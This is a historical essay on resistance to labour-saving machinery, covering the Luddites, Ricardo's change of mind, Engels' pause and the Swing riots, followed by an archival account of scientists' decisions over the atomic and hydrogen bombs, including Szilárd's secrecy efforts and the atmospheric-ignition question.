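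Crowding probably explains more of the early fall in weavers' wages than the power loom does. The number of weavers rose by 56,000 between 1806 and 1820 while their pay collapsed, as one would expect in a trade that anyone could enter and few could afford to leave. Spinning machines had helped draw them in. The power loom fits the later decline better. It spread fast in the 1820s and 1830s, and the number of handloom weavers then fell from 240,000 in 1831 to 53,000 in 1847. The Lancashire rioters of 1812 were right about what the power loom would do, but their wages were already falling for other reasons.

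Most weavers could not choose between their looms and the factory. Factory weaving employed 11,000 people in 1820, and mill owners preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control. Landes thought instead that weavers stayed at their looms out of obstinacy, because they preferred independence to better-paid factory discipline. That discipline was a real hardship, which wage figures don't measure. E. P. Thompson described how a man who entered the mill became a "hand", whereas a weaver's family worked together, ate when it chose and could talk or sing at the loom.

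### Ricardo changes his mind

Ricardo had formed his early, hopeful view of machinery while spinning machines were making work for weavers. When the economist John Barton wrote to him in 1817 that machinery could reduce the demand for labour, Ricardo rejected the argument, and in 1819 he told the Commons that "machinery did not lessen the demand for labor". But in a chapter he added to his *Principles* in 1821, he wrote that his opinion had undergone "a considerable change". He warned that something that raised the country's net revenue could also "render the population redundant, and deteriorate the condition of the labourer" (quoted in Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*), meaning that owners' incomes could rise while the demand for workers fell. That June he wrote in a letter that if machinery could do all the work that labour did, there would be no demand for labour.

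Acemoglu and Johnson think events persuaded Ricardo, since he already knew Barton's argument. He entered Parliament in 1819 and sat on a committee on poor relief while weavers were protesting about their pay. That August, troops broke up a crowd of perhaps 60,000 people calling for political reform in Manchester, many of them angry about conditions in weaving. Acemoglu and Johnson's guess is reasonable, but nobody has found a document in which Ricardo gives the weavers as his reason. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and his colleagues read the chapter more mildly, and think Ricardo still expected higher productivity to increase saving, and with it the demand for labour, in the long run.

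### When machines raise wages

Many economists have assumed that if workers produce more, employers will compete to hire them and wages will rise. Acemoglu and Johnson object that this confuses average productivity with marginal productivity, which is the amount one more worker would add to output.

Suppose ten weavers make 100 yards of cloth a day, and an eleventh would add another ten yards. The owner then installs power looms that two people can run, and who together make 200 yards a day. Output per worker rises from 10 yards to 100, but a third worker would add almost nothing, so the owner has no reason to hire one. The eight weavers who lost their jobs can't push wages up by going elsewhere unless other employers want to hire them.

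Other employers may want the displaced workers for two reasons. The machine may make a product so cheap that sales soar, and then the same industry, or a related one, needs more people for the jobs machines can't do. Weaving after 1780 is the standard example. New technology may also create tasks that did not exist before. Acemoglu and Johnson think this began in Britain with the railways of the 1830s at the earliest, and became widespread only after about 1850, when industry needed many more people for design, repair and clerical work. They consider new tasks the more powerful source of demand for workers, because automation alone tends to reduce labour's share of income even where it raises wages.

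They add that workers need some bargaining power to claim a share of the gains. Before 1832 fewer than one man in ten could vote. The law banned unions until 1824, while factory owners could agree among themselves not to hire a man who had quit a neighbour's mill. The effect of this weak bargaining position on wages is hard to measure. Handloom weavers were too numerous and too scattered to bargain well under any law, and a legal union could not have kept up the price of their cloth for long once power looms could make cloth much more cheaply. Factory workers fit the argument better, because their real wages rose little between 1820 and about 1850 while their output grew rapidly.

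### Engels' pause

Weavers might have suffered while other workers prospered, so historians compare wages across the whole economy with output per worker. In *Capital Accumulation, Technological Change, and the Distribution of Income*, Allen (2005) estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 37 per cent between 1800 and 1840 while real wages stagnated and the rate of profit doubled. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) named this period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory towns in 1845. He reported that profits took a growing share of national income, at the expense of both workers and landowners, until about the middle of the century, and that real wages then rose in line with productivity.

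The estimated size of the pause in real wage growth depends heavily on the price of bread. Historians largely agree about how much money workers earned, but less about what it would buy. Between 1815 and 1851, real wages rose by 21 per cent according to Charles Feinstein, 25 per cent according to Allen and 51 per cent according to Gregory Clark. Feinstein assumed that bread and flour took about 30 per cent of a working family's budget, while Clark at first assumed 18.5 per cent, based partly on a political pamphlet from 1734. Allen tested both shares against the amount of wheat available in the country. Clark's share implied that people ate much less wheat than was available, and Feinstein's implied that they ate more, so Allen settled on 28.5 per cent. Clark later raised his share, but he still finds a much lower peak in prices around 1815.

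Estimates of real wage growth also depend on which wages are used. Morgan Kelly, Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda built a national measure from farm wages and found that real wages rose only 8 to 13 per cent between 1770 and 1833, depending on the price index. Over the same years, Feinstein's wage series gives a rise of 21 per cent and Clark's gives 40 per cent. Acemoglu and Johnson, who set out these differences, prefer Allen's prices. They also point out that real wages hardly rose before the 1810s, even on Clark's figures, and that all the estimates show steady growth from the middle or late 1830s.

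Crafts makes a different objection in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*. He accepts that output per worker grew faster than workers' living standards, but denies that employers took the difference. If a mill hand's output of cloth doubles while the price of cloth halves, his employer receives the same money for his work as before and can't pay him more without cutting into profit. The worker's unchanged wage now buys twice as much cloth, but no more bread if the price of bread has stayed the same. Crafts finds that British wages, measured against the prices of what workers produced, grew about as fast as productivity, so labour's share of national income changed little. He concludes that the Industrial Revolution is not a good example of labour-saving technology badly damaging that share.

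If Crafts is right, the fairness claim is weaker for the country as a whole, because there was no great transfer from workers to owners. But that would not make the politicians right to tell the Luddites they were mistaken. Lauderdale's claim that every improvement soon created more demand for labour was true of spinning in the 1780s but false for handloom weavers. Other workers waited decades before the gains increased what they could buy. Mokyr and his colleagues observe that, by many estimates, the wait was longer than an average working life.

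### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

The best measurements of what machine-breaking achieved come from farming. In winter, when farms had little other work, labourers threshed wheat by hand, beating the grain loose from its husks. Threshing provided up to half of their winter income. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, and after 1810 it spread faster as it became cheaper and more reliable. A horse-driven machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-driven one about ten times.

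In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to smash threshing machines, and by the end of the year rioters had attacked 514 of them. Over two years the Swing riots, named after the "Captain Swing" who signed the threatening letters, spread to 45 counties and produced more than 3,000 incidents, including arson, looting and attacks on officials. A special commission passed 252 death sentences.

Historians have blamed the riots on machines, but also on a bad harvest, the enclosure of common land, Irish migrants, the Poor Laws (the system of parish relief) and news of revolution in France. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tried to isolate the effect of the machines by comparing 9,674 parishes. Since nobody had kept a register of threshing machines, they searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830 for advertisements that mentioned one. Most were notices of farms for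 sale or rent that listed a machine among the equipment, and a few came from manufacturers who named their customers. They found advertisements for machines in 466 parishes, and added machines recorded in government-sponsored surveys of farming. Local historians had already compiled a list of the riots from court records and newspapers.

Riots broke out in 13.6 per cent of parishes with no recorded machine and in 26.1 per cent of those with one. After allowing for population density, the number of farm workers, distance from the first riot and other factors, Caprettini and Voth found that each recorded machine was associated with about 0.39 more riots, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish.

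This does not yet show that machines caused riots. Farmers who feared their labourers may have avoided buying machines, which would hide part of the effect. Some other feature of a parish might have encouraged both machines and riots. The advertisements also missed most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had appeared in an advertisement.

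### Using soil to test for cause

An experimenter would solve the first two problems by assigning threshing machines at random. Caprettini and Voth used heavy clay soil as a natural substitute for random assignment. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay because it was hard to work. Parishes on clay therefore had fewer machines, for a reason unrelated to how rebellious their labourers were. Economists call such a factor an *instrumental variable*. It must affect the suspected cause, and it must affect the outcome only through that cause.

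Other things being equal, a parish entirely on heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than a parish with no heavy soil. If the difference in machines explains the whole difference in riots, each machine caused 0.218 ÷ 0.034, or about 6.4, riots.

This is 16 times the simple estimate. *Rage Against the Machines* (Voth and Caprettini, 2017), the earlier version of the study, which they revised in 2019, gives several reasons for the gap. The simple estimate is too low if farmers avoided machines in unruly parishes, a problem that the estimate based on soil avoids. The soil estimate also applies specifically to parishes where farmers bought a machine because the land suited wheat. These parishes employed many people in summer, so a machine that took away the winter work would have left an unusual number of them idle.

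They also mention errors in counting the machines, but probably understate how much these matter. If advertisements caught only one machine in nine everywhere, the true difference between clay parishes and others was about 0.3 machines, not 0.034, and each machine, recorded or not, accounted for about 0.7 riots. So 6.4 is best read as the number of riots per *recorded* machine.

The method also fails if soil affected riots in some other way. For example, wheat farming may have left labourers idle in winter even without machines, in which case parishes with light soil would have had more unrest anyway. Caprettini and Voth reply that these parishes did not have more unrest before 1830. Parishes with heavy and light soil also had similar population densities, shares of farm workers and spending on the poor. In a working paper, Caprettini and Voth calculate that their result would remain statistically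 significant unless about three quarters of soil's effect on riots came about in other ways. These checks make it likely that machines caused many of the riots, but they don't show how many.

In their published paper, Caprettini and Voth appear to report the gap between winter and summer unemployment as the level of winter unemployment. They write that winter unemployment was 7.6 per cent where machines had spread and 5.5 per cent elsewhere. But in their summary table, average winter unemployment is 12.8 per cent, and 5.5 is the average difference between winter and summer. They describe 5.5 the same way in the working paper, and say that machines added 2.1 points to it. The corrected figures still support the labourers' complaint, since machines made no difference to unemployment in summer and increased it in winter, when people would have been threshing.

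The link between machines and riots was much weaker where labourers had other ways to make a living. In the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing town, it was only a third as strong as in the more distant half. It was also weaker where enclosure had taken less common land. Caprettini and Voth call these results suggestive, because they could not use the soil method on the smaller groups. But the result for towns fits the history of cotton, where resistance to spinning machines faded once displaced spinners could take up weaving.

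### What happened to the machines afterwards

In 1952 Hobsbawm wrote that machine-breaking by farm labourers "seems to have been the most effective of all", because threshing machines did not return on anything like the old scale. He and George Rudé repeated the judgement in *Captain Swing* (1969), their history of the riots. Voth and Caprettini tested it in their working paper by checking whether parishes near the attacks bought fewer machines afterwards.

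They searched newspapers from eight years between 1832 and 1853 for advertisements that mentioned threshing machines or mowing machines, which also saved labour. Parishes suited to wheat had more use for threshing machines in any period, so the comparison covered only parishes within 35 kilometres of an attack. Among these, a parish at the average distance from an attack had 42 per cent more of the machines than a parish where an attack had taken place. They also traced where inventors lived when registering patents. Outside the big manufacturing centres, a parish at the average distance from an attack, 32 kilometres, had a third more inventors in the decade after the riots than a parish where an attack had taken place.

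According to the working paper's abstract, adoption and patenting slowed "for decades". The evidence covers two decades for machines but only one for patents, since the data stop in 1843. The published article omits the finding from both its abstract and its conclusion. Lack of space may explain the omission, but the finding still rests on a working paper, in a series whose publisher warns that the contents are often preliminary.

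The evidence for this finding is also weaker than the evidence linking machines to riots, because it does not use differences in soil. It compares places near the violence with places farther away, adjusting for earlier machines or patents, population and region. Riot districts may have differed in other ways that made farmers there slower to invest. The advertisements could also mislead, because someone selling a farm where crowds had recently smashed threshing machines might not have mentioned owning one. Still, the estimate for machines grew larger as the adjustments were added, which is some reassurance that obvious differences between the parishes did not produce it.

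Even if the finding is right, it concerns local delay, and Hobsbawm's claim was about the whole country. Suppose a parish with riots ended up with 10 machines and a quiet one with 14. If each would have had 14 without the riots, the country lost four machines. If each would have had 12, and makers sold the quiet parish the two machines that farmers in the other no longer dared to buy, the country lost none. If each would have had 20, but news of Swing frightened farmers everywhere, the country lost 16. The difference between the parishes is four machines in every case, so telling these cases apart would require a national count of threshing machines before and after 1830, which Voth and Caprettini do not have.

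By national counts, the number of power looms in Britain rose about fortyfold in the two decades after the attacks of 1812. The attacks may have slowed the increase, but they did not prevent it. Threshing machines were probably easier to hold back. Farmers paid the poor rates that supported labourers in winter, so a farmer who gave up his threshing machine paid more in wages but recovered part of that through lower poor rates. A manufacturer who gave up power looms had no such compensation, and his competitors' looms were getting faster.

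## What the archives show about the decisions to build nuclear weapons

A mill owner who gave up power looms risked losing customers to his competitors, while the physicists who started work on the atomic bomb feared that Nazi Germany would build it first. Several of them were also among the first to see how dangerous the bomb would be. They left far more papers than the Luddites did, so we can follow their reasons from one decision to the next, although some of the best-known stories come from what they recalled years later.

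### Szilárd's attempts at secrecy

Leó Szilárd was a Hungarian physicist who fled to England in 1933 to escape Nazi persecution of Jews. That September he read that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had called talk of atomic power "moonshine". By his own account, Szilárd was waiting at a London traffic light when he saw how Rutherford could be wrong. A neutron is one of the particles in an atom's nucleus. If one neutron could make an atom release two, and each of these did the same to another atom, the number of reactions would double at every step. About 80 doublings would reach every atom in a kilogram of uranium.

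Szilárd had read an H. G. Wells novel in which nations fight with atomic bombs, and he realised that a chain reaction might make such bombs possible. He applied for a patent on the idea in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty in 1936 to keep it secret. Historians disagree about his purpose. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) treats the patent as an attempt to control what others did with the idea. But the historian Alex Wellerstein told Katja Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), that Szilárd mainly wanted British officials to take an interest and pay for research. Grace later wrote a case study of Szilárd for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from AI. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military.

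Physicists who ignored Szilárd in the 1930s had good reasons. Nobody knew of a reaction that released more neutrons than it used up, and Wellerstein points out that the patent combined one good idea with many wrong ones. In December 1938 Szilárd himself gave up and wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw it. That month in Berlin, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered that neutrons could split uranium atoms, a process called fission.

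Szilárd, now in New York, saw that fission might release the extra neutrons he needed. He asked Enrico Fermi, an Italian refugee at Columbia University, to keep the possibility quiet, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 per cent and called it remote. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10 per cent was not remote if they might die of it. Szilárd later said that he and Fermi had both wanted to be conservative. To Fermi this meant playing down the danger, and to Szilárd it meant assuming the danger was real and taking precautions.

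Experiments in March 1939 showed that uranium released about two neutrons for each one it absorbed. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history page, quotes Szilárd's recollection that he had little doubt that night that "the world was headed for grief". He and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, voted to delay publishing, and Fermi, outvoted, agreed. Szilárd's friends then proposed a pact to laboratories in Britain, France, Denmark and the United States. Scientists would still send their papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them, and the laboratories would exchange manuscripts privately.

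Leading British physicists promised their support. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted that secrecy would work but went along with it. The plan failed because Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. Weart found several reasons. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and his team feared losing credit and funding if someone else published first. They thought a bomb was many years away at best. A mistake in an American news release also led them to believe that the main result was already public. They had heard about the pact only from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia, and might have taken it more seriously if it had come from Fermi or Bohr.

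Joliot's team published its count of neutrons on 22 April. Scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments, and official research followed in both countries. Weart thinks the pact came "within an inch of success". Even if Joliot had joined, the pact could probably have achieved only a delay. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022), a study by an Oxford philosopher, reports that Fermi, Joliot and the American physicist Robert Oppenheimer each thought of a chain reaction within about a week of the news of fission.

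Secrecy worked better in 1940, when war had made more scientists willing to accept it. Szilárd persuaded a Princeton physicist, Louis Turner, to withhold a paper that pointed the way to a plutonium bomb. Fermi lost his temper when Szilárd asked him not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbed very few neutrons, but the head of his department intervened and Fermi kept it secret. German physicists got the same measurement wrong, ruled out graphite (a form of carbon) for their reactors, and relied instead on heavy water, which they could never get enough of. In the summer of 1940, Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, persuaded American journals to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists that decided which to hold back.

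Weart suggests that publishing the carbon measurement might have changed the course of the war. Ord is less sure, because Soviet scientists published an accurate figure in a prominent American journal in 1940 and the Germans seem not to have noticed. According to MIRI's summary, Grace thinks Szilárd probably slowed the German project, but that this may have made little difference because the Germans were far behind for other reasons. The secrecy also alerted Soviet scientists, who saw that well-known American physicists had stopped publishing and guessed why.

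Breit's committee circulated sensitive papers among the people working on fission, so none of this was technological restraint. Szilárd wanted to keep the bomb from Germany while trying to speed up the American work.

### From the Einstein letter to the Manhattan Project

In July 1939 Szilárd worried that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. He visited Albert Einstein, who knew the Queen of the Belgians, and the visit led to a letter to President Roosevelt, which Einstein signed on 2 August. It warned that a new kind of bomb might be possible and that Germany might be working on it. Roosevelt set up a committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. At its first meeting, Szilárd recalled, an army colonel told the physicists that it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good, but the committee promised $6,000.

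In February 1940, a year after begging Joliot not to publish, a frustrated Szilárd used the threat of publication to try to get the U.S. government to act. He sent a journal a paper on how to make a chain reaction in uranium and graphite, but asked the editor to delay printing it. Einstein let the White House know that the paper would appear unless someone held it up.

Wellerstein thinks the decisive push for the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, came from Britain. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* gives the usual account, that Einstein's letter eventually led to the project, but Wellerstein thinks some other part of the government would soon have started a similar committee without it. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, calculated that a bomb would need only a small amount of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal. A British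 committee concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible and sent its report to Briggs, who filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working in Britain, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had answered. He persuaded several influential Americans, and Roosevelt approved a larger programme in October 1941.

Vannevar Bush, the engineer who coordinated American war research, had resisted speeding up the work until the British report changed his mind. Late in 1942 he pushed for full production, predicting that it would cost $400 million and deliver bombs around the end of 1944. The project cost about $2 billion and delivered its first bomb in July 1945. Ord calculates that the United States spent about $15 million on the bomb in the first three years and more than 100 times as much in the next three. At its peak in June 1944, the project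 employed 125,000 people.

This history partly supports the inevitability claim. All five major powers in the war looked into the bomb, so the idea was not going to disappear. But the way one bureaucrat filed papers helped to stall the American programme, and Ord thinks it very unlikely that the United States would have had a bomb during the war without British help. It is uncertain whether anyone would have spent such a sum in peacetime.

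### Why Germany did not try

In the winter of 1941–42 the German army asked its physicists whether they could produce a nuclear weapon in time for the war. They thought they could not, and the army gave up control of most of the research. In June 1942 Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist in the programme, met Albert Speer, the armaments minister. Speer offered support and was surprised by how little the physicists asked for. They continued a small reactor programme, but Germany never attempted a *sprint*, a crash programme to obtain the weapon before a rival did.

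Historians explain this in different ways. Mark Walker stresses that when the army made its decision, German leaders still hoped for a fairly short war, so a weapon that would take years to build seemed irrelevant. Thomas Powers argues in *Heisenberg's War* (1993) that Heisenberg deliberately discouraged the project. Paul Lawrence Rose argues that Heisenberg would have built a bomb for Hitler but misunderstood the physics.

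The best evidence on Heisenberg comes from Farm Hall, an English country house where the British held ten German scientists in 1945 and secretly recorded them. When Heisenberg heard about Hiroshima, he at first refused to believe it, then gave an explanation implying that a bomb needed about a ton of uranium-235. A week later he gave his colleagues a much better calculation. This counts against Powers, since a man who had secretly known how to build the bomb would hardly have needed to work it out again. But a German army report of February 1942 had estimated that a bomb would need 10 to 100 kilograms, which was roughly right, so Rose's explanation can't account for the whole programme. Walker's explanation fits the dates best and doesn't depend on guessing Heisenberg's motives.

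*Are you really in a race?*, an essay comparing the Manhattan Project with later crash programmes, also cites Germany's shortage of labour and raw materials, and Heisenberg's inability to promise that fission would not set the atmosphere on fire. Speer's memoirs only weakly support this last reason. In the passage that Ord quotes, Speer recalls that Hitler was not pleased by the possibility but sometimes joked about it, and thought such a disaster was a long way off. Speer also says that Hitler already saw little benefit in the subject.

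German leaders turned down the bomb because it would take too long and cost too much, so we can learn little from their decision about whether warnings can stop a technology.

### Was it right to start?

After the war Einstein said he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb. *Are you really in a race?* argues that the scientists were wrong to think they were in a race, and that their work may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade.

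Ord defends the decision to start building the bomb, given what people knew at the time. Scientists in Germany had discovered fission, and the German government took an interest early. By April 1942 German physicists had a reactor experiment that produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did. Frisch later explained that he had not dropped the idea of a bomb because "very probably some German scientists had had the same idea". The worst outcome was that Hitler alone would have the bomb, and the obvious protection was an Allied bomb. Ord accepts that signs of American work slightly accelerated the German programme, so the race probably raised the chance of a German bomb. He still thinks it was reasonable to worry most about a German monopoly.

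Ord also argues that Germany could have afforded the bomb, based on the doubtful claim that it spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. The historian Michael Neufeld estimates that the rocket programme cost about half a billion dollars, roughly a quarter of the cost of the American bomb, though it was a heavy burden on a smaller economy. Ord thinks Germany's real weakness was a lack of exceptional scientists, because half of the German nuclear physicists whose work others cited before 1933 had emigrated.

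Ord's case for starting in 1941 is strong. Nobody in London or Washington could rule out a German bomb, and waiting for proof might have meant waiting until Germany had one. But the case depended on the Allies not knowing how far Germany had got, and they could have found out more. Ord finds it surprising that they did so little spying on the German programme, given how much they feared it. Fear of a German bomb was a good reason to begin the project, but it was also a reason to keep checking whether Germany was still trying to build one.

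### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 Teller raised the possibility that a single atomic test could kill everyone. The explosion would be hotter than anything that had ever occurred on Earth, and it might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse together. That would release energy, which would heat the surrounding air and make more nuclei fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Oppenheimer took the idea to his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. This suggests that Compton would have given up the race to avoid this danger.

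Hans Bethe, a German-born physicist, and others soon concluded that a nuclear explosion could not ignite the atmosphere. The physicists Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the argument in report LA-602, dated August 1946. That was a year after the first nuclear test, though Bethe remembered Konopinski working on the problem during the war.

For the fire to spread, burning air would have to gain energy from fusion faster than it lost energy as radiation. Konopinski and his colleagues compared the two rates at different temperatures, using assumptions that favoured ignition, and found that losses "always overcompensate the gains", as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. They called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor, and the fire could grow if this ratio fell below 1. The lowest value they found was about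 1.6, at roughly 100 billion degrees. To heat enough air to that temperature, a bomb would have to be larger than 1,000 cubic metres, according to the passage in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, and even then another form of energy loss would put the fire out. Konopinski and his colleagues still called for more work, because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support.

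The claim that the scientists put the chance of disaster at three in a million is common but doubtful. It comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after interviewing Compton. In her account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been greater than about three in a million, and the calculation came out slightly lower. But Buck was reporting a conversation about events 17 years earlier, and nobody has found a wartime calculation that gives such a probability. LA-602 compares rates of energy gain and loss rather than giving a probability. Bethe publicly rejected the idea that there had been any such chance. In a 1991 interview, which undefined314 quotes on a physics forum, he said Konopinski had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible".

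Ord accepts the physics but criticises the procedure. Secrecy prevented any outside review, and the scientists wanted the bomb to work. He suggests they should have asked a separate team to repeat the analysis and another to make the strongest case against going ahead. He also points to Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Los Alamos expected an explosion equal to 5 million tons of TNT and got one three times as large, because the designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Ord argues that if experts could make that mistake after years of work, the chance of an error in the earlier calculation was not negligible.

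The comparison is fair as a warning about expert confidence, but it probably overstates the risk. The Castle Bravo designers were trying to predict the size of an explosion, and an error in either direction would have shown. To rule out ignition, scientists only had to show that energy losses exceeded gains, and the margin was much wider at the temperatures a fission bomb could produce than at 100 billion degrees. Ord's point about who decided is harder to answer. A handful of scientists in one country judged a risk to the whole world, and nobody outside the project knew about it.

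### After the German threat ended

In November 1944 American investigators in Strasbourg captured papers showing that Germany was nowhere near building a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had joined the British team at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, because he feared Hitler would get one. When he learned late that year that the Germans had given up, he asked to leave, and he returned to Britain at Christmas. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who quit for reasons of conscience before the bomb was ready.

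Rotblat explained himself in a 1985 essay. He wrote that in March 1944 he had heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. The reason he heard most often for staying was scientific curiosity. People wanted to see whether their predictions were right and planned to debate the bomb's use afterwards. Others hoped to save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat wrote this 40 years later, so we can't be sure of the exact words or how common each reason was, but other scientists gave similar accounts. Robert Wilson, who led a research division at Los Alamos, later regretted that it had not even occurred to him to leave when Germany surrendered.

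Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, where Szilárd was now chief physicist, argued more as their work wound down. A committee under James Franck, a German refugee and Nobel laureate, finished a report on 11 June 1945. It warned that the United States could not keep its monopoly for more than a few years, and that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for international control. The committee asked the government to demonstrate the bomb first in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of other nations.

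Franck took the report to Washington but could not see Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, so he left it with Stimson's office. There is no good evidence that Stimson read it. A panel of four scientists (Oppenheimer, Fermi, Compton and Ernest Lawrence) considered the same question and reported on 16 June that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

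Szilárd then wrote a petition to President Truman, and 70 scientists signed the final version of 17 July. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published the terms of surrender in detail and Japan had refused them, and to weigh his moral responsibilities himself before deciding. They warned that if rival powers possessed such weapons without control, American cities would be "in continuous danger of sudden annihilation". Szilárd sent the petition through official channels, where Groves held it up. It reached Stimson's office on 1 August, a week after the military had received its orders to drop the bomb, and Truman apparently never saw it.

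A poll suggests that Szilárd had some support. In July the Chicago laboratory asked 150 of its scientists how the United States should use the bomb. Only 15 per cent chose whatever use would be most effective militarily. The largest group, 46 per cent, chose a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. The wording was ambiguous, however, since some people could have regarded Hiroshima as a military demonstration.

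### The hydrogen bomb

The United States decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb nearly five years after Germany's defeat, so fear of Germany can't explain that decision. In a hydrogen bomb, a fission explosion makes light atoms fuse. Teller had been working on the idea since 1942, but his design, known as the Super, was far from workable.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years earlier than most American officials had expected. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission now ran the American programme, and one of its members, Lewis Strauss, called for an intensive effort to build the Super. The commission asked its General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists and engineers under Oppenheimer, for advice. The committee met at the end of October and thought there was a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but all eight members present opposed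 a crash programme.

Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wrote that a weapon with no limit on its power might become "a weapon of genocide". They wanted the United States to renounce it outright and set an example. If the Soviet Union built one anyway, they argued, America's large stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate. Fermi and Rabi, in the minority, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but made their opposition partly conditional. They proposed asking other countries to promise not to develop it. They argued that inspectors would not be needed at first, because other countries could probably detect a test from a distance.

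Teller and Lawrence lobbied for the hydrogen bomb. Teller feared that the Soviet Union would get it first, and wrote in 1950 that it was not the scientist's job to decide whether to build it. Strauss told Truman that moral arguments were unlikely to dissuade the Soviet government. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, considered a Soviet monopoly intolerable and called giving up the weapon unilaterally "foolhardy altruism". They asked for research into whether it was feasible, but did not yet demand mass production.

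On 31 January 1950 Truman met the three officials he had asked to advise him on the hydrogen bomb. R. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official, recalled that Truman asked whether the Russians could build one. When they said yes, he replied that there was no choice. The meeting lasted about seven minutes. Truman announced that work on the bomb would continue, and in March he approved preparations for testing and production.

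Calculations in 1950 showed that Teller's design would probably not work. Early in 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanisław Ulam found a better one, which used radiation from a fission bomb to compress the fusion fuel. Oppenheimer dropped his opposition. He explained in 1954 that the 1949 programme had been "a tortured thing", but that the new design was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that".

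In 1952 Bush and other advisers suggested postponing the first full test of a hydrogen bomb to allow time to seek an agreement with Moscow, but the government went ahead. On 1 November 1952 the United States exploded a device with the force of about 10 million tons of TNT, some 700 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. It weighed around 80 tons and no aircraft could have carried it. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a smaller weapon that used some fusion and had the force of 400,000 tons of TNT. It tested a true two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

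Whether American restraint would have worked depends on how Moscow would have responded. Herbert York, a physicist who directed a weapons laboratory in the 1950s, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could safely have waited. In November 1952 it tested a pure fission bomb more powerful than the Soviet weapon of 1953, so it would have had both a deterrent and time to catch up. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bombs, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and pressed ahead. They can both be right, because Sakharov's account is strong evidence that Stalin would not have followed an American example, while York argued that waiting would have carried little risk even then. Fermi and Rabi's proposed mutual promise is hard to judge because Truman never offered it.

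### Why the work went on

Ord describes how American physicists in 1943 feared that Germany might use radioactive material to poison Allied food, and began working out how to do the same. They chose suitable isotopes and studied how to spread them. Then they decided that Germany was unlikely to try it, and American research stopped. This episode is a counterexample to a claim in a blog post about Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb project. The post, *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"*, concludes from the hydrogen bomb that people will apparently build any weapon they can.

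That episode also shows how closely the work could depend on fear of a rival. The same fear explains why the refugees began, and Truman's question in 1950 shows that it still mattered. But in the winter of 1944–45, the main project's managers kept to a strict timetable for producing bombs before the war ended. If fear of Germany had been the only cause, the project should have slowed down by then. Some of the managers had come to see Japan and the Soviet Union as new reasons to build the bomb.

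Money and organisation help explain why so few people reconsidered. More than half of the wartime spending came in 1944, much of it on giant factories. Szilárd recalled that when he visited James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, in May 1945, Byrnes told him that Congress would want to know what it had got for $2 billion. His account fits the political problem that officials would have faced if the bomb had gone unused. Such momentum explains less about the hydrogen bomb. In January 1950 the United States had a weapons laboratory and people eager to use it, but it had not yet spent large sums on this weapon.

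Scientists also lost control as the project grew. In 1940 an admiral observing a meeting of the Briggs committee suggested that the physicists could censor themselves as they saw fit. Wellerstein describes how control of secrecy then passed from individual scientists to the journals, to civilian officials and finally to the army, so that by 1945 Szilárd's petition had to go through Groves. But access to the government was not enough to stop a weapon. Oppenheimer and Fermi had access in June 1945 and recommended using the bomb. They had it again in 1949 and recommended against building the hydrogen bomb, but Truman overruled them. Scientists disagreed each time, so politicians could choose which experts to believe.

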